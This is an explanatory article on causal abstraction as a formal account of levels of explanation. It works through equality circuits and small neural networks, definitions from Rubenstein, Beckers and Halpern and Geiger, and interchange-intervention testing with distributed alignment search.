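# Causal abstraction as a formal theory of how levels of explanation are related

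## What are levels of explanation, and what is a causal model?

Causal abstraction is a mathematical account of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Scientists often move between coarse and fine descriptions. A forecaster explains a storm by a front and an area of low pressure rather than by the motion of air molecules, and a programmer explains a wrong total by a faulty loop rather than by the states of transistors. Both the coarse and the fine descriptions are causal because they imply what would happen if something were different. The theory states the conditions under which the coarse description's implications agree with those of the fine one. Causality researchers developed its main definitions in the late 2010s, and Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and colleagues applied it to artificial neural networks.

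Causal abstraction interests philosophers because of an older problem about minds. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an imaginary neuroscience without practical limits, in which researchers can record a brain's activity in any detail while its owner performs a task, and can alter that activity with perfect precision. Philosophers and scientists from Hilary Putnam to David Marr have argued that such researchers would still be far from a good explanation of thought, because their facts would be at the wrong level.

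The word "level" has many uses. In *Levels* (2015), Craver lists levels of abstraction, aggregation, processing, realization, size and several more, and warns that people switch between them without noticing. Two of these uses are relevant to causal abstraction.

### Marr's levels of analysis

Marr (1982), who studied vision, introduced his levels with the example of a supermarket cash register. His *computational* level covers what the machine does and why, but not, despite the name, the steps of its computation. The register adds because addition fits what people expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, splitting them into two piles and paying for each doesn't change it either, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Marr held that these rules define addition. That is slightly too strong, since addition on a clock face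 also obeys all four, but it doesn't affect his main point that the reasons for adding come from shopping rather than from the machine.

The steps belong to the level of *representation and algorithm*. A machine that adds must represent its numbers in some form. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, and binary makes it easy to see whether it is a power of two, while Roman numerals make multiplication hard. There are usually several procedures for adding numbers in a given form. Cash registers mostly use the one that children learn, which adds the rightmost digits first and carries when a sum exceeds nine.

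The remaining level, *implementation*, concerns the physical form of the device. A child with a pencil and a till with transistors may follow the same algorithm. Marr also describes a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to run a standard tic-tac-toe algorithm that cannot lose.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled. Some algorithms run more efficiently than others on given hardware, and the task rules some out, but a wide choice remains at each level. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, stress that the "why" part of the computational level requires investigators to look outside the system, at the environment in which it works. For example, someone who studied only a cash register's wiring could not learn that shops give refunds.

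### Levels of mechanism

Biologists often use "levels" to mean wholes and parts. In philosophy of biology, a mechanism is a collection of parts whose organised activity produces some phenomenon, and those parts may themselves be mechanisms. In *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, Craver and Bechtel (2007) define one thing as being at a lower level than another exactly when it is one of the components that, organised together, carry out something the other does.

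Craver illustrates this with memory. At the top level, an animal learns to run efficiently through a maze. One component of the mechanism for this learning is the hippocampus, a brain region that neuroscientists think forms a map of the maze. Changes at the synapses between its cells, through a process called long-term potentiation, partly explain how it acquires the map. One level further down, NMDA receptors, which are molecules in the cell membrane, contribute to this process.

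A part belongs in this hierarchy only if its activity contributes to what the whole does, a relation philosophers call *constitutive relevance*. In Craver's example, the muscles in a pool player's arm contribute to his winning shot but his hair does not, though both are parts of him. This requirement makes levels of mechanism local. There is no answer to whether the hippocampus is at a higher or lower level than some part of the kidney, because neither contributes to the workings of the other.

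Marr's levels are three ways of describing the same system, while levels of mechanism relate a whole to its working parts. Unlike a spring or a transistor, the carrying procedure is not a component of the till.

### Causal models and hard interventions

Causal abstraction starts from the *causal model* rather than from either of these schemes. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule (its *mechanism*) that fixes its value from the values of other variables. The word "mechanism" can mislead here, because it means a mathematical function, not an organised collection of parts.

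In symbols, a causal model is a pair M = (V, F). V is the set of variables, and each variable X has a set Val(X) of possible values. F contains one function F_X for each variable X. This function takes the values of certain other variables, the *parents* of X, and returns a value for X. A diagram of the model has an arrow from each parent to its child. If no chain of arrows leads back to its own start, one can *run* the model by working out the variables that have no parents first, then the others, each after its parents. This gives every variable exactly one value.

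Geiger and colleagues use a small circuit as their example. It has seven variables, each with the value 0 or 1. Four of them, A1 to A4, are inputs. The mechanisms of the other three all test for equality (engineers call such a device an XNOR gate):

- B1 = 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise
- B2 = 1 if A3 equals A4, and 0 otherwise
- C = 1 if B1 equals B2, and 0 otherwise

For the input (1,1,1,0), A1 and A2 are equal, so B1 = 1. A3 and A4 differ, so B2 = 0. Because B1 and B2 differ, C = 0.

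A *hard intervention* sets a variable to a fixed value, which overrides its mechanism and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. If the input stays at (1,1,1,0) and we set B2 to 1, the constant 1 replaces B2's equality test, so A3 and A4 no longer affect B2. A3 is still 1, A4 is still 0, and B1 is still 1. The mechanism of C is also unchanged, and since B1 and B2 are now equal, C changes from 0 to 1.

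Setting a variable differs from observing it. Someone who observes B2 = 1 in an ordinary run can infer that A3 and A4 are equal. That inference fails after the intervention, because B2 is 1 even though A3 and A4 differ, which never happens in an ordinary run of the circuit. Intervening on B2 therefore shows which variables depend on it without changing the variables it depends on.

Geiger and colleagues connect this with the view, which they take from the philosopher James Woodward and others, that explaining an outcome means finding what makes a difference to it. C is 0 on this input because B1 and B2 differ. This explanation also covers what would have happened otherwise: setting B2 to 1 would have made C equal to 1, and so would setting B1 to 0.

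### The hierarchical equality task

The circuit solves a simplified version of the *hierarchical equality task* from psychology, which Geiger and colleagues trace to work by David Premack in 1983. In the task, the subject sees two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. For example, the answer is "yes" for two identical triangles and two identical faces, and also for two different shapes and two different faces. In the circuit, B1 stands for whether the first pair matches, B2 for whether the second does, and C for whether B1 and B2 have the same value.

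Psychologists are interested in the task because it requires judging a relation between relations, which some of them have taken as a mark of abstract thought. Humans can do it, even children as young as two, but children that young need some explicit symbolic support, as do chimpanzees. Experiments with other primates and with pigeons have not shown success. The circuit is one hypothesis about how a successful subject might do the task, by comparing the objects within each pair and then comparing the results.

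### A neural network as a causal model

An artificial neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are its *units*, and each unit's value is a number called its *activation*. Units are arranged in *layers*, and the activations of the input layer are the network's input. Each unit in a later layer multiplies the activations of the layer before it by fixed numbers, the *weights*, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. A common function is ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a *feedforward* network, influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so there are no loops, and one can run the network from input to output just like the circuit.

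Here is a network of thirteen units, based on one that Geiger and colleagues constructed by hand, that solves the equality task for inputs of 0 and 1. X1 to X4 are the inputs, H1 to H4 and K1 to K4 form two intermediate ("hidden") layers, and Y is the output. An output of 0 means "alike", and any output above 0 means "not alike".

| Unit | Mechanism | Activation on (1,1,1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | ReLU(X1 − X2) | 0 |
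| H2 | ReLU(X2 − X1) | 0 |
| H3 | ReLU(X3 − X4) | 1 |
| H4 | ReLU(X4 − X3) | 0 |
| K1 | ReLU(H1 + H2 − H3 − H4) | 0 |
| K2 | ReLU(H3 + H4 − H1 − H2) | 1 |
| K3 | ReLU(H1 + H2) | 0 |
| K4 | ReLU(H3 + H4) | 1 |
| Y | ReLU(K1 + K2 − 0.99·K3 − 0.99·K4) | 0.01 |

The output of 0.01 means "not alike", which agrees with C = 0 in the circuit. If the minus signs in the last row were plus signs, the output would be 1.98 whenever both pairs differ, which is the wrong verdict. Hard interventions work here as they did before. Fixing H3 at 0 on the same input makes K2 and K4 fall to 0, so Y also falls to 0 and the verdict changes to "alike".

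Real networks get their weights from training, in which a program adjusts them in small steps until the outputs are good on many examples. The resulting weights are seldom this tidy, but they are still just numbers in a file. Anyone who has the file can write out every mechanism, run the network on any input and compute the effect of any intervention, limited only by the available computing power. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts networks with brains, economies and the weather, which can't be examined this completely. Yet the paper grants that knowing all the low-level causal facts is not enough to understand the principles behind a network's behaviour. It looks for that understanding at Marr's algorithmic level, though whether the formal theory captures that level is debatable.

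Behaviour alone cannot identify the algorithm. Consider a rival to the equality circuit that compares A1 with A3, compares A2 with A4, and then checks whether those two results agree. It gives the same output as the original on all sixteen possible inputs, because each circuit outputs 1 exactly when an even number of the inputs are 1. Inside, they differ. On (1,1,0,0) the original's two intermediate variables are both 1 and the rival's are both 0. (With more than two kinds of object, some inputs would separate the circuits by their outputs too.)

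The table of units specifies everything that happens between input and output, not just behaviour, but it has no row for "A3 equals A4". In the thirteen-unit network, a reader can notice that H3 and H4 are both 0 exactly when X3 and X4 are equal, and might conclude that the network compares the members of each pair. A trained network can have thousands of units and weights without any visible pattern. It may contain no such group of units, or many candidate groups, and the list of mechanisms includes no rule for choosing among them. So a complete low-level description is not enough to establish which algorithm the network runs, or whether it runs one at all. Establishing that requires a further condition that determines when a claim about B1 and B2 is true of a model that contains only units and weights.

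## When is one causal model an abstraction of another?

A high-level causal model usually counts as an abstraction of a low-level one if two procedures give the same result for every intervention being considered. The first is to intervene on the low-level model, run it, and translate the outcome into high-level terms. The second is to translate the intervention into high-level terms and run the high-level model under it. If the results always match, anyone using the high-level model can correctly predict the high-level effects of those interventions.

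Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, turned this idea into a definition, which the review *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022) treats as the first of its kind. Their motivating example is total cholesterol, which researchers used to treat as a cause of heart disease, though some experiments found that raising it increased the risk and others that it reduced it. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, and the current consensus is that LDL raises the risk while HDL lowers it. A diet can raise the total through either kind, so a model with total cholesterol as its only cause can't predict how such a diet will affect the risk of heart disease.

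### Exact transformations

For models without randomness, the condition is:

τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i))

- L is the low-level model and H is the high-level model. (H1 to H4, with numbers, are still units of the equality network.)
- i is an intervention on L, and "L under i" is L with its mechanisms changed in that way.
- Run(...) is the complete list of values that a model's variables take when we run it.
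- τ (tau) takes a complete state of L and returns a complete state of H.
- ω (omega) takes an intervention on L and returns an intervention on H.

H is an *exact transformation* of L if the equation holds for every intervention that ω covers. Each model comes with a list of allowed interventions, and ω must reach every intervention on H's list. Otherwise, H would allow interventions that correspond to none of those allowed on L. Rubenstein and colleagues stated the condition for models with random background factors, where each side of the equation is a probability distribution over high-level states instead of a single state.

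They also require ω to preserve a natural order among interventions. Removing one bulb from a room comes before removing two, because someone who has removed one can go on to remove the other. In general, one intervention comes before another if the second makes all the same settings and some more.

Without this requirement, ω could map two compatible low-level interventions to conflicting high-level ones. Suppose that X1 is always 1, X2 is random, and the high-level variable Y1 is their sum. Setting X2 to 0 makes the sum 1, so ω could map this intervention to setting Y1 to 1. Setting both X1 and X2 to 0 makes the sum 0, so ω could map that intervention to setting Y1 to 0. The equation holds in both cases. But the second low-level intervention only extends the first by also setting X1, while Y1 can't be set to both 1 and 0.

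Rubenstein and colleagues prove that several familiar simplifications, including averaging, are exact transformations. Suppose L has the mechanisms Z1 = W1 + 3·W2 and Z2 = 2·W1, and H has two variables, the average of the W's and the average of the Z's. Each unit of W1 adds 1 + 2 = 3 to the sum of the Z's, and each unit of W2 adds 3 + 0 = 3. The average of the Z's is therefore always three times the average of the W's, however a given total is divided between W1 and W2. If Z2 were equal to W1 instead, a unit of W1 would add 2 and a unit of W2 would add 3, and the simplification would fail. The settings (2,0) and (0,2) for the W's have the same average, but the average of the Z's would be 2 in the first case and 3 in the second.

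The result also requires that every intervention we allow set all the W's together or all the Z's together. If we set W1 alone while W2 varies at random, the average is not fixed, so this intervention does not correspond to any setting of the average.

Another of their results covers processes that change over time and then settle into a final state. Under certain conditions, a model of only the final state is an exact transformation of a model of the whole process. The high-level model may contain loops, in which two variables each depend on the other, even though the low-level model has none.

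### Where exact transformations are too permissive

An abstraction should ignore only inessential differences. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformations can ignore essential ones too.

The equation has almost no content when there are few interventions and background conditions to check. Any two deterministic models, however unrelated, can satisfy it if each has one fixed set of background conditions, with probability 1, and the only intervention allowed on either is doing nothing. Each model then reaches only one state, so the equation holds if τ sends every state of one model to the state the other reaches. A similar map makes it hold in the opposite direction, so a model of the tides would count as an abstraction of a model of a cash register, and vice versa. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) contains related cases, in which the transformation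 is exact even though the high-level model can lose a causal link, or τ can shuffle values that merely have the same probability.

Beckers and Halpern's first repair is the *uniform transformation*, which must work whatever probabilities we assign to the low-level background conditions. They prove that a transformation is uniform exactly when some map takes each low-level background condition to a high-level one for which the equation holds. This requirement leaves too much freedom in the choice of τ to exclude their unrelated pair of models, although Beckers and Halpern say that it does exclude them. If τ sends every state of the cash register to the same state of the tides, we can map every background condition of the register to the tidal background condition that produces that state, and the equation holds.

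The choice of ω is also too free. Beckers and Halpern describe two models with the same two binary variables, which can be thought of as a switch and a lamp. In the first model, the lamp copies the switch, and the allowed interventions set only the switch. In the second, the lamp is independent of the switch, and the allowed interventions set both to the same position. Let τ leave every state unchanged, and let ω match "set the switch to on" with "set both to on", and likewise for off. Each model is then a uniform transformation of the other, although only the first has a causal link from switch to lamp.

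The freedom in τ also allows H to contain more than L does. Suppose H is a copy of L with one extra variable, a master switch, and all the other mechanisms in H behave arbitrarily when the switch is off. If τ always sets the switch to on, the equation does not constrain what happens when it is off. So H counts as an abstraction of L even though H is more detailed.

### From tau-abstraction to constructive abstraction

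Beckers and Halpern remove both freedoms in what they call a *τ-abstraction*. τ must map at least one low-level state to each high-level state, and τ must determine ω. The first requirement rules out a τ that maps all the states of the cash register to a single state of the tides, or one that maps every state to the master switch being on. To determine ω for a low-level intervention, we apply τ to every low-level state that agrees with the intervention. If the resulting high-level states are exactly the ones that agree with some high-level intervention, ω maps the low-level intervention to that high-level one. Otherwise, ω is undefined for the low-level intervention.

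For example, suppose L models an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, and two advertisements that influence their votes. H includes the advertisements, the number of yes votes in each group, and the winner, but not the individual votes. Setting all 33 votes in a group fixes that group's count, so this intervention has a counterpart in H. Setting only voter 3 to "yes" has no counterpart, because it rules out a count of 0 but leaves 1 to 33 possible, whereas setting the count in H fixes it at one number.

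The rule also excludes the switch and lamp example. Since τ maps every state to itself, ω must map every intervention to itself, but the two models allow different interventions.

In a *strong* τ-abstraction, every possible high-level intervention must also have a low-level counterpart, and the equation must hold for every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart, not just for a chosen list. Some sensible simplifications fail this requirement. For example, H might describe a 100 by 100 grid of black or white pixels with two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts can never differ by more than 2,500. Setting the upper count to 5,000 makes left counts below 2,500 impossible, so one can't set the upper count and leave the left count free to take any value. One can only set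 both counts together.

In another example, L has an object's velocity v, height h and mass m, and H has its kinetic energy ½mv² and potential energy 9.81mh. If we set only the mass, v and h can still produce any combination of energies, so by the rule this intervention is equivalent to doing nothing in H. But changing the mass of an object with a given velocity and height changes both energies. H is therefore not a strong τ-abstraction of L, though it is a τ-abstraction if we only allow interventions that set velocity, height and mass together.

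In both examples the high-level variables overlap, because the two counts share pixels and the two energies share the mass. *Constructive abstraction* rules out this overlap. It is a strong τ-abstraction in which each high-level variable depends only on its own group of low-level variables, and no two groups share a variable. Any low-level variables that H ignores form one further group. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful notion in practice, and all the examples from Rubenstein and colleagues satisfy it.

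### The equality network, worked in full

Geiger and colleagues, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a slightly more flexible version of constructive abstraction, in which the map for a group need not cover every value the group could take. In their example, they obtain the equality circuit from the previous section's thirteen-unit network by grouping its units as follows.

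| Circuit variable | Group of units | Map from the group to the variable |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | X1, X2, X3, X4, one each | the same value |
| B1 | H1 and H2 | 1 if they are equal, 0 otherwise |
| B2 | H3 and H4 | 1 if they are equal, 0 otherwise |
| C | Y | 1 if Y is 0 or less, 0 otherwise |
| none | K1, K2, K3, K4 | none |

Together, the maps in the last column form τ. They also determine ω, under which setting a whole group of units corresponds to setting its circuit variable to the mapped value. ω does not cover interventions on only part of a group, such as H1 alone, or interventions on K1 to K4.

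The paper prints the last two weights into Y as 0.99, but they should be -0.99. Geiger and colleagues' formula for a larger version of the network, in *Causal Abstraction*, does subtract both terms.

Checking the equation for every case takes less work than one might expect. K1 to K4, and therefore Y, depend on the first hidden layer only through the sums p = H1 + H2 and q = H3 + H4. K1 and K2 add up to the difference between p and q, without its sign, so

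Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99·(p + q))

Each input is 0 or 1. The variable p is 0 if the inputs in the first pair match and 1 if they differ, and q is defined the same way for the second pair, so p and q have four possible combinations of values.

| p | q | Y | C according to the map | B1, B2 and C in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
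| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The network and the circuit agree in every row. They agree under interventions as well as in ordinary runs, because Y depends on the values of p and q, not on how those values were set.

Now for a single intervention, step by step. On the input (1,1,1,0), as before, H1 to H4 are 0, 0, 1 and 0, Y is 0.01, and C is 0. On the input (1,0,0,0) the first pair differs, and H1 and H2 are 1 and 0. We copy these two activations into the run on (1,1,1,0) and hold them there, which is known as an *interchange intervention*. H3 and H4 keep their values of 1 and 0. The rest of the network then works out as follows:

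- K1 = ReLU(1 + 0 − 1 − 0) = 0
- K2 = ReLU(1 + 0 − 1 − 0) = 0
- K3 = ReLU(1 + 0) = 1
- K4 = ReLU(1 + 0) = 1
- Y = ReLU(0 + 0 − 0.99 − 0.99) = 0

So the map now gives C = 1 instead of 0. For the other side of the equation, we keep the circuit's input at (1,1,1,0) and set B1 to 0. B2 is also 0 because A3 and A4 differ, and C is 1 because B1 and B2 are equal. Both sides give the same complete state, with inputs (1,1,1,0), B1 = B2 = 0, and C = 1. The output "alike" is wrong for the actual input, but it is what the equality algorithm returns when B1 is set to 0, meaning that the first pair differs, and the network returns it too.

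The same grouping excludes the rival circuit, which compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4. The rival's two intermediate variables are both 1 on (0,0,0,0) and both 0 on (1,1,0,0), but every hidden unit of the network is 0 on both inputs. X1 to X4 are already assigned to the four input variables, and the remaining units have identical activations on the two inputs, so no map from those units can give 1 for one input and 0 for the other. Although the two circuits behave alike, only one is a constructive abstraction of this network.

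### Why the maps must be partial

The activations of a network can be any real numbers, and inputs of 0 and 1 produce only a few of them. Suppose someone sets H1 and H2 to 1 and 0, and H3 and H4 to 0.001 and 0. No such input produces the value 0.001. The network's output is

0.999 − 0.99·1.001 ≈ 0.008

which is above 0, so C = 0. If we apply the equality test to these activations, both pairs of units are unequal, B1 and B2 are both 0, and the circuit gives C = 1.

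Counting (0.001, 0) as a match also fails. If H1 and H2 are both 0, the output is 0.001 − 0.00099 = 0.00001, so C is again 0. But in the circuit, B1 and B2 would both be 1, so C would be 1. As long as only an output of exactly 0 means "alike", neither value of B2 fits this pair of activations. The map for B2 therefore has to be *partial*, meaning it assigns no value to (0.001, 0), and the equation does not apply to that pair.

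Geiger and colleagues note that their version of constructive abstraction concerns interventions that set values the model reaches on its inputs, while exact transformations in general may also cover interventions that set other values. Beckers and Halpern require maps that cover every value, so by their stricter definition the circuit would not be a constructive abstraction of this network under this grouping. Under the more flexible version, the circuit may correctly describe how the network handles the activations its inputs produce without predicting what happens if someone sets the units to other values.

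### Marginalisation, variable merge and value merge

Geiger and colleagues prove that any grouping of this kind, with its maps, is a combination of three simpler operations. The equality network provides an example of each.

- *Marginalisation* removes variables and links their parents directly to their children. Without K1 to K4, Y depends directly on H1 to H4.
- *Variable merge* joins several variables into one. H1 and H2 become a single variable with values such as (1,0).
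- *Value merge* treats several values of a variable as the same. (1,0) and (0,1) both become 0, for "differ".

Value merge matters in ordinary explanation too. Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that pecks at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked a target because it was crimson would be misleading, since the bird would have pecked a scarlet target as well. Merging crimson and scarlet into "red" removes a distinction that doesn't affect whether the bird pecks.

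A value merge can also go too far, as in another example from the same paper. Geiger and colleagues simplify a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, X1 and X2. Its hidden units are Y1 = ReLU(X1 − X2), Y2 = ReLU(X2 − X1) and Y3 = X1 + X2, and its output Z is half their sum. For the input (3,5), the hidden units are 0, 2 and 8, and Z is 5. They marginalise Y3, so that Z depends on X1 and X2 directly, and merge Y1 and Y2 into a pair. These steps are sound, but they then reduce the pair to a single yes-or-no variable for whether X1 is at least as large as X2, and let Z return X1 if it is and X2 if it isn't.

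The simplified model gives the right output on every ordinary run, but the last step breaks the condition. If the input is (7,1) and we set the pair to (0,2), its value on the input (3,5), the network outputs ½·(0 + 2 + 8) = 5. In the simplified model, this intervention sets the variable to "no", so Z returns X2, which is 1. The pair (0,2) encodes that X2 is larger by 2, and the network uses that amount to compute Z, so merging (0,2) with (0,3) or (0,10) discards a difference that affects the output.

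Geiger and colleagues also apply the operations to bubble sort, an algorithm that repeatedly goes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Marginalising the individual comparisons gives a model of the list after each pass. Then merging all the later passes and keeping only the value on which each position settles gives a model with an unsorted list as input and a sorted list as output.

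### Interventionals and intervention algebras

Constructive abstraction needs a separate group of units for each high-level variable, and networks often don't have such groups. In another example from *Causal Abstraction*, a network computes whether two inputs X1 and X2 are both 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit carries information about both inputs. The input (1,1) gives activations of 1.28 and 0.60, (1,0) gives 0.94 and −0.34, and (0,1) gives 0.34 and 0.94.

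Suppose we want to intervene on the hidden layer so that the network treats X1 as 0 and still uses the true value of X2. We have to change the activations to 0.34 and 0.94 if the input is (1,1), and change both to 0 if it is (1,0). No hard intervention on the two units works for both inputs, because the right values depend on the values the units would otherwise have had.

Geiger and colleagues therefore widen the notion of intervention. A *soft intervention* replaces a variable's mechanism with another function instead of a constant. An *interventional* is any operation that turns old mechanisms into new ones, so the result can depend on the old mechanism. If Y has the mechanism "is X greater than 5?", a hard intervention might set Y to "true", a soft intervention might replace the mechanism with "is X at most 5?", and an interventional might negate whatever the mechanism returns.

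Interventionals include every function from models to models over the same variables, so in general they are too unconstrained to count as changes to separate parts of a model. Hard interventions on different variables, by contrast, give the same result in either order, and when two hard interventions target the same variable, the later one overrides the earlier one. An *intervention algebra* is a set of operations that combine in exactly the way that hard interventions on some set of variables do. Negation does not belong to an intervention algebra because negating twice restores the original mechanism, whereas setting a variable to the same value twice has the same effect as setting it once.

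Setting a single digit of a number does fit the pattern. If a variable's mechanism returns 472, setting the tens digit to 0 gives 402. Setting the tens digit to 5 afterwards gives 452, the same result as without the first step. The tens and units digits can also be set in either order. These operations behave exactly like hard interventions on a model that has one variable for each digit, although they are not hard interventions on the number itself, because the result depends on its other digits.

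### Translation

The move from numbers to digits changes the variables without losing any information. A *translation* (Geiger and colleagues write "bijective translation") does this for a whole model. It is a reversible map τ from the complete states of one model to the complete states of another, with no two states going to the same place and none left out. The translated model needs no separate construction, since τ determines its mechanisms:

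new mechanisms(v) = τ(old mechanisms(τ⁻¹(v)))

We convert the values v of the new variables back into old values, apply the old mechanisms, and convert the result into new values. For the network with rotated coordinates, τ rotates them back by 20 degrees. One translated hidden variable then equals X1 and the other equals X2, and each can form its own group.

Geiger and colleagues prove that a translation is always an exact transformation. Every hard intervention on the translated model corresponds to an interventional on the original, which translates the outcome of the old mechanisms, overwrites the chosen variables, and translates back. These interventionals always form an intervention algebra. For the turned network, this procedure yields the operation that treats X1 as 0. When the input is (1,1), that operation changes 1.28 and 0.60 to 0.34 and 0.94.

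A translation can change much more than a model's coordinates. Geiger and colleagues describe a variant of the equality circuit with two intermediate variables, D1 and D2. D1 tests whether A1 equals A2, as B1 does. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D2. In this variant D1 affects nothing, and no variable stands for whether the second pair matches. But the variant's state still determines B2, which is 1 exactly when D1 and D2 are equal. The map that replaces D2 with the result of comparing D1 and D2, and leaves every other variable unchanged, is reversible and translates the variant into the original circuit.

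However, simple interventions on the original become complicated ones on the variant. Setting B1 to 1 in the original has the same effect as setting D1 to 1 in the variant and also giving D2 a new mechanism, which tests whether A3 equals A4 and ignores A1 and A2. Before the intervention, no variable in the variant holds the result of that comparison.

Geiger and colleagues call the combination of a translation and a constructive abstraction *abstraction-under-translation*. How much one can conclude from it depends on which translations one allows, such as only rotations, only linear maps, or all reversible maps.

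### A stronger condition on single mechanisms

Researchers have kept proposing new definitions. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, find no consensus on when to use each of several closely related ones. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes combine, to give a single form to exact transformations, constructive abstraction, and versions that allow translation.

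In their account, constructive abstraction is easier to understand from the top down. "Set B1" corresponds to "set H1 and H2" before we choose any values. ω maps low-level interventions to high-level ones because, once we choose values, several low-level interventions have the same high-level effect. For example, setting H1 and H2 to (1,0) and setting them to (0,1) both amount to setting B1 to 0.

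Lorenz and Tull also propose a stricter notion, *mechanism-level* abstraction. Rubenstein and colleagues' equation compares the results of running whole models. Lorenz and Tull's condition also requires each high-level mechanism to match a particular arrangement of low-level mechanisms. The equality network satisfies this condition too, on the activations that its inputs produce. The mechanisms of H1 and H2 together implement B1's equality test, those of H3 and H4 implement B2's, and those of K1 to K4 and Y implement C's. Lorenz and Tull leave open how many typical examples of abstraction would satisfy the condition.

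## How is a claimed abstraction tested on a trained neural network?

Someone who builds a network by hand can decide where each variable of an algorithm goes. Nobody makes that decision for a trained network, so researchers have to guess an algorithm, guess where its variables are, and test both guesses together. The usual test repeats the interchange intervention from the previous section for many pairs of inputs:

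1. Write the algorithm down as a causal model.
2. For each intermediate variable, choose a group of units that might hold it.
3. Pick two inputs, the *base* and the *source*. Run the network on the source and record the group's activations.
4. Run the network on the base while holding the group at the recorded activations.
5. Run the algorithm on the base with the variable set to its value on the source.
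6. Compare the two outputs.

The share of swaps after which the outputs agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA.

The procedure does not require knowing how the activations encode the variable. Geiger and colleagues explain in *Causal Abstraction* that the activations an input produces stand for the value the algorithm computes on that input. This rule gives no consistent map if two inputs produce the same activations but the algorithm computes different values for them, which is why the rival circuit in the previous section is not an abstraction of the equality network.

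The thirteen-unit equality network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 combinations of base and source. If we place B1 (whether the first pair matches) in H1 and H2 together, the network's output agrees with the algorithm's for all 256 combinations. If we place B1 in H1 alone, the outputs agree for 176, an IIA of 69%. H1 is 1 for the pair (1,0) but 0 for (0,1), so it misses half of the mismatches. For example, with base (0,0,0,0) and source (0,1,0,0), the algorithm's answer changes to "not alike", but the network's stays at "alike" because H1 is 0 on both inputs. A unit with no influence on the output would score 50%, because half of the sources give B1 the value it already has.

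Geiger and colleagues ran every case for a larger handmade network with three kinds of object: 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs for each variable, and 531,441 combinations when B1 and B2 take their values from different sources. The full equation held in all of them, not just for the outputs. Trained networks usually have far too many possible inputs for this, so researchers test a sample.

### Why trained networks need a rotation

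A swap can fail even when the algorithm is right, because networks often store a variable as a pattern across many units, each of which also takes part in other patterns. Researchers call this *distributed* coding.

The previous section described a network that computes whether two inputs are both 1 and whose hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a version that rotates them the other way. Its hidden activations are −0.34 and 0.94 for the input (0,1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1,1), and it outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. Suppose the first unit holds the first input, and take (0,1) as the base and (1,1) as the source. Replacing the base's first input with the source's gives the algorithm two 1s, so it returns "true". Making the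 same replacement in the network's first hidden unit gives activations of 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, so the network returns "false".

If we first rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, each coordinate equals one input. We swap the first coordinate, rotate forward again, and get 0.60 and 1.28. These add up to 1.88, and the network returns "true", as the algorithm does.

Here we know the angle because we know the weights. For other networks, Geiger and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns the rotation. It uses an orthogonal matrix R, meaning one that preserves lengths and angles, and replaces the activations of a layer with

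R⁻¹(keep(R·h_base) + swap(R·h_source))

Here h_base and h_source are the layer's activations on the two inputs. "Swap" keeps the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero, and "keep" does the opposite. The network then continues from the new activations. A training program compares the resulting output with the algorithm's and adjusts R in small steps to bring the two outputs closer. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. The researcher still chooses the layer and the number of coordinates.

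In the formal theory, R is a translation, and assigning the rotated coordinates to variables is the grouping that constructive abstraction requires. Geiger and colleagues note that other reversible maps, including non-linear ones, are also possible in principle but harder to compute.

### The hierarchical equality experiment

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the hierarchical equality task. They represented each object by a random list of numbers and trained a network with three hidden layers on 1.92 million examples, until it answered correctly on all of them and on objects that were not in the training data. They then tested three algorithms that all solve the task. One computes both equality relations, one computes only whether the first pair matches, and one stores the first object and does all the comparisons in the last step. They learned R for each algorithm from 640,000 examples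 of a base with its sources, and set aside another 19,200 for testing.

| Intermediate variables of the algorithm | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | Layer 1 without rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.67 | 0.60 and 0.73 |
| First relation only | 0.85–0.99 | 0.54–0.65 | 0.64 and 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.49–0.52 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.50 and 0.46 |

The ranges cover layers of 16 and 32 units and different numbers of swapped coordinates. In the last column, the first figure comes from a search through groups of neighbouring units, and the second comes from the assignment of whole units closest to the learned rotation.

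The network's first layer seems to represent both relations, and by the second layer they are much harder to separate. Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the coordinates that represented the first relation encoded the first object's identity. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was about 0.50, so those coordinates seem to encode the relation rather than the objects it could be computed from.

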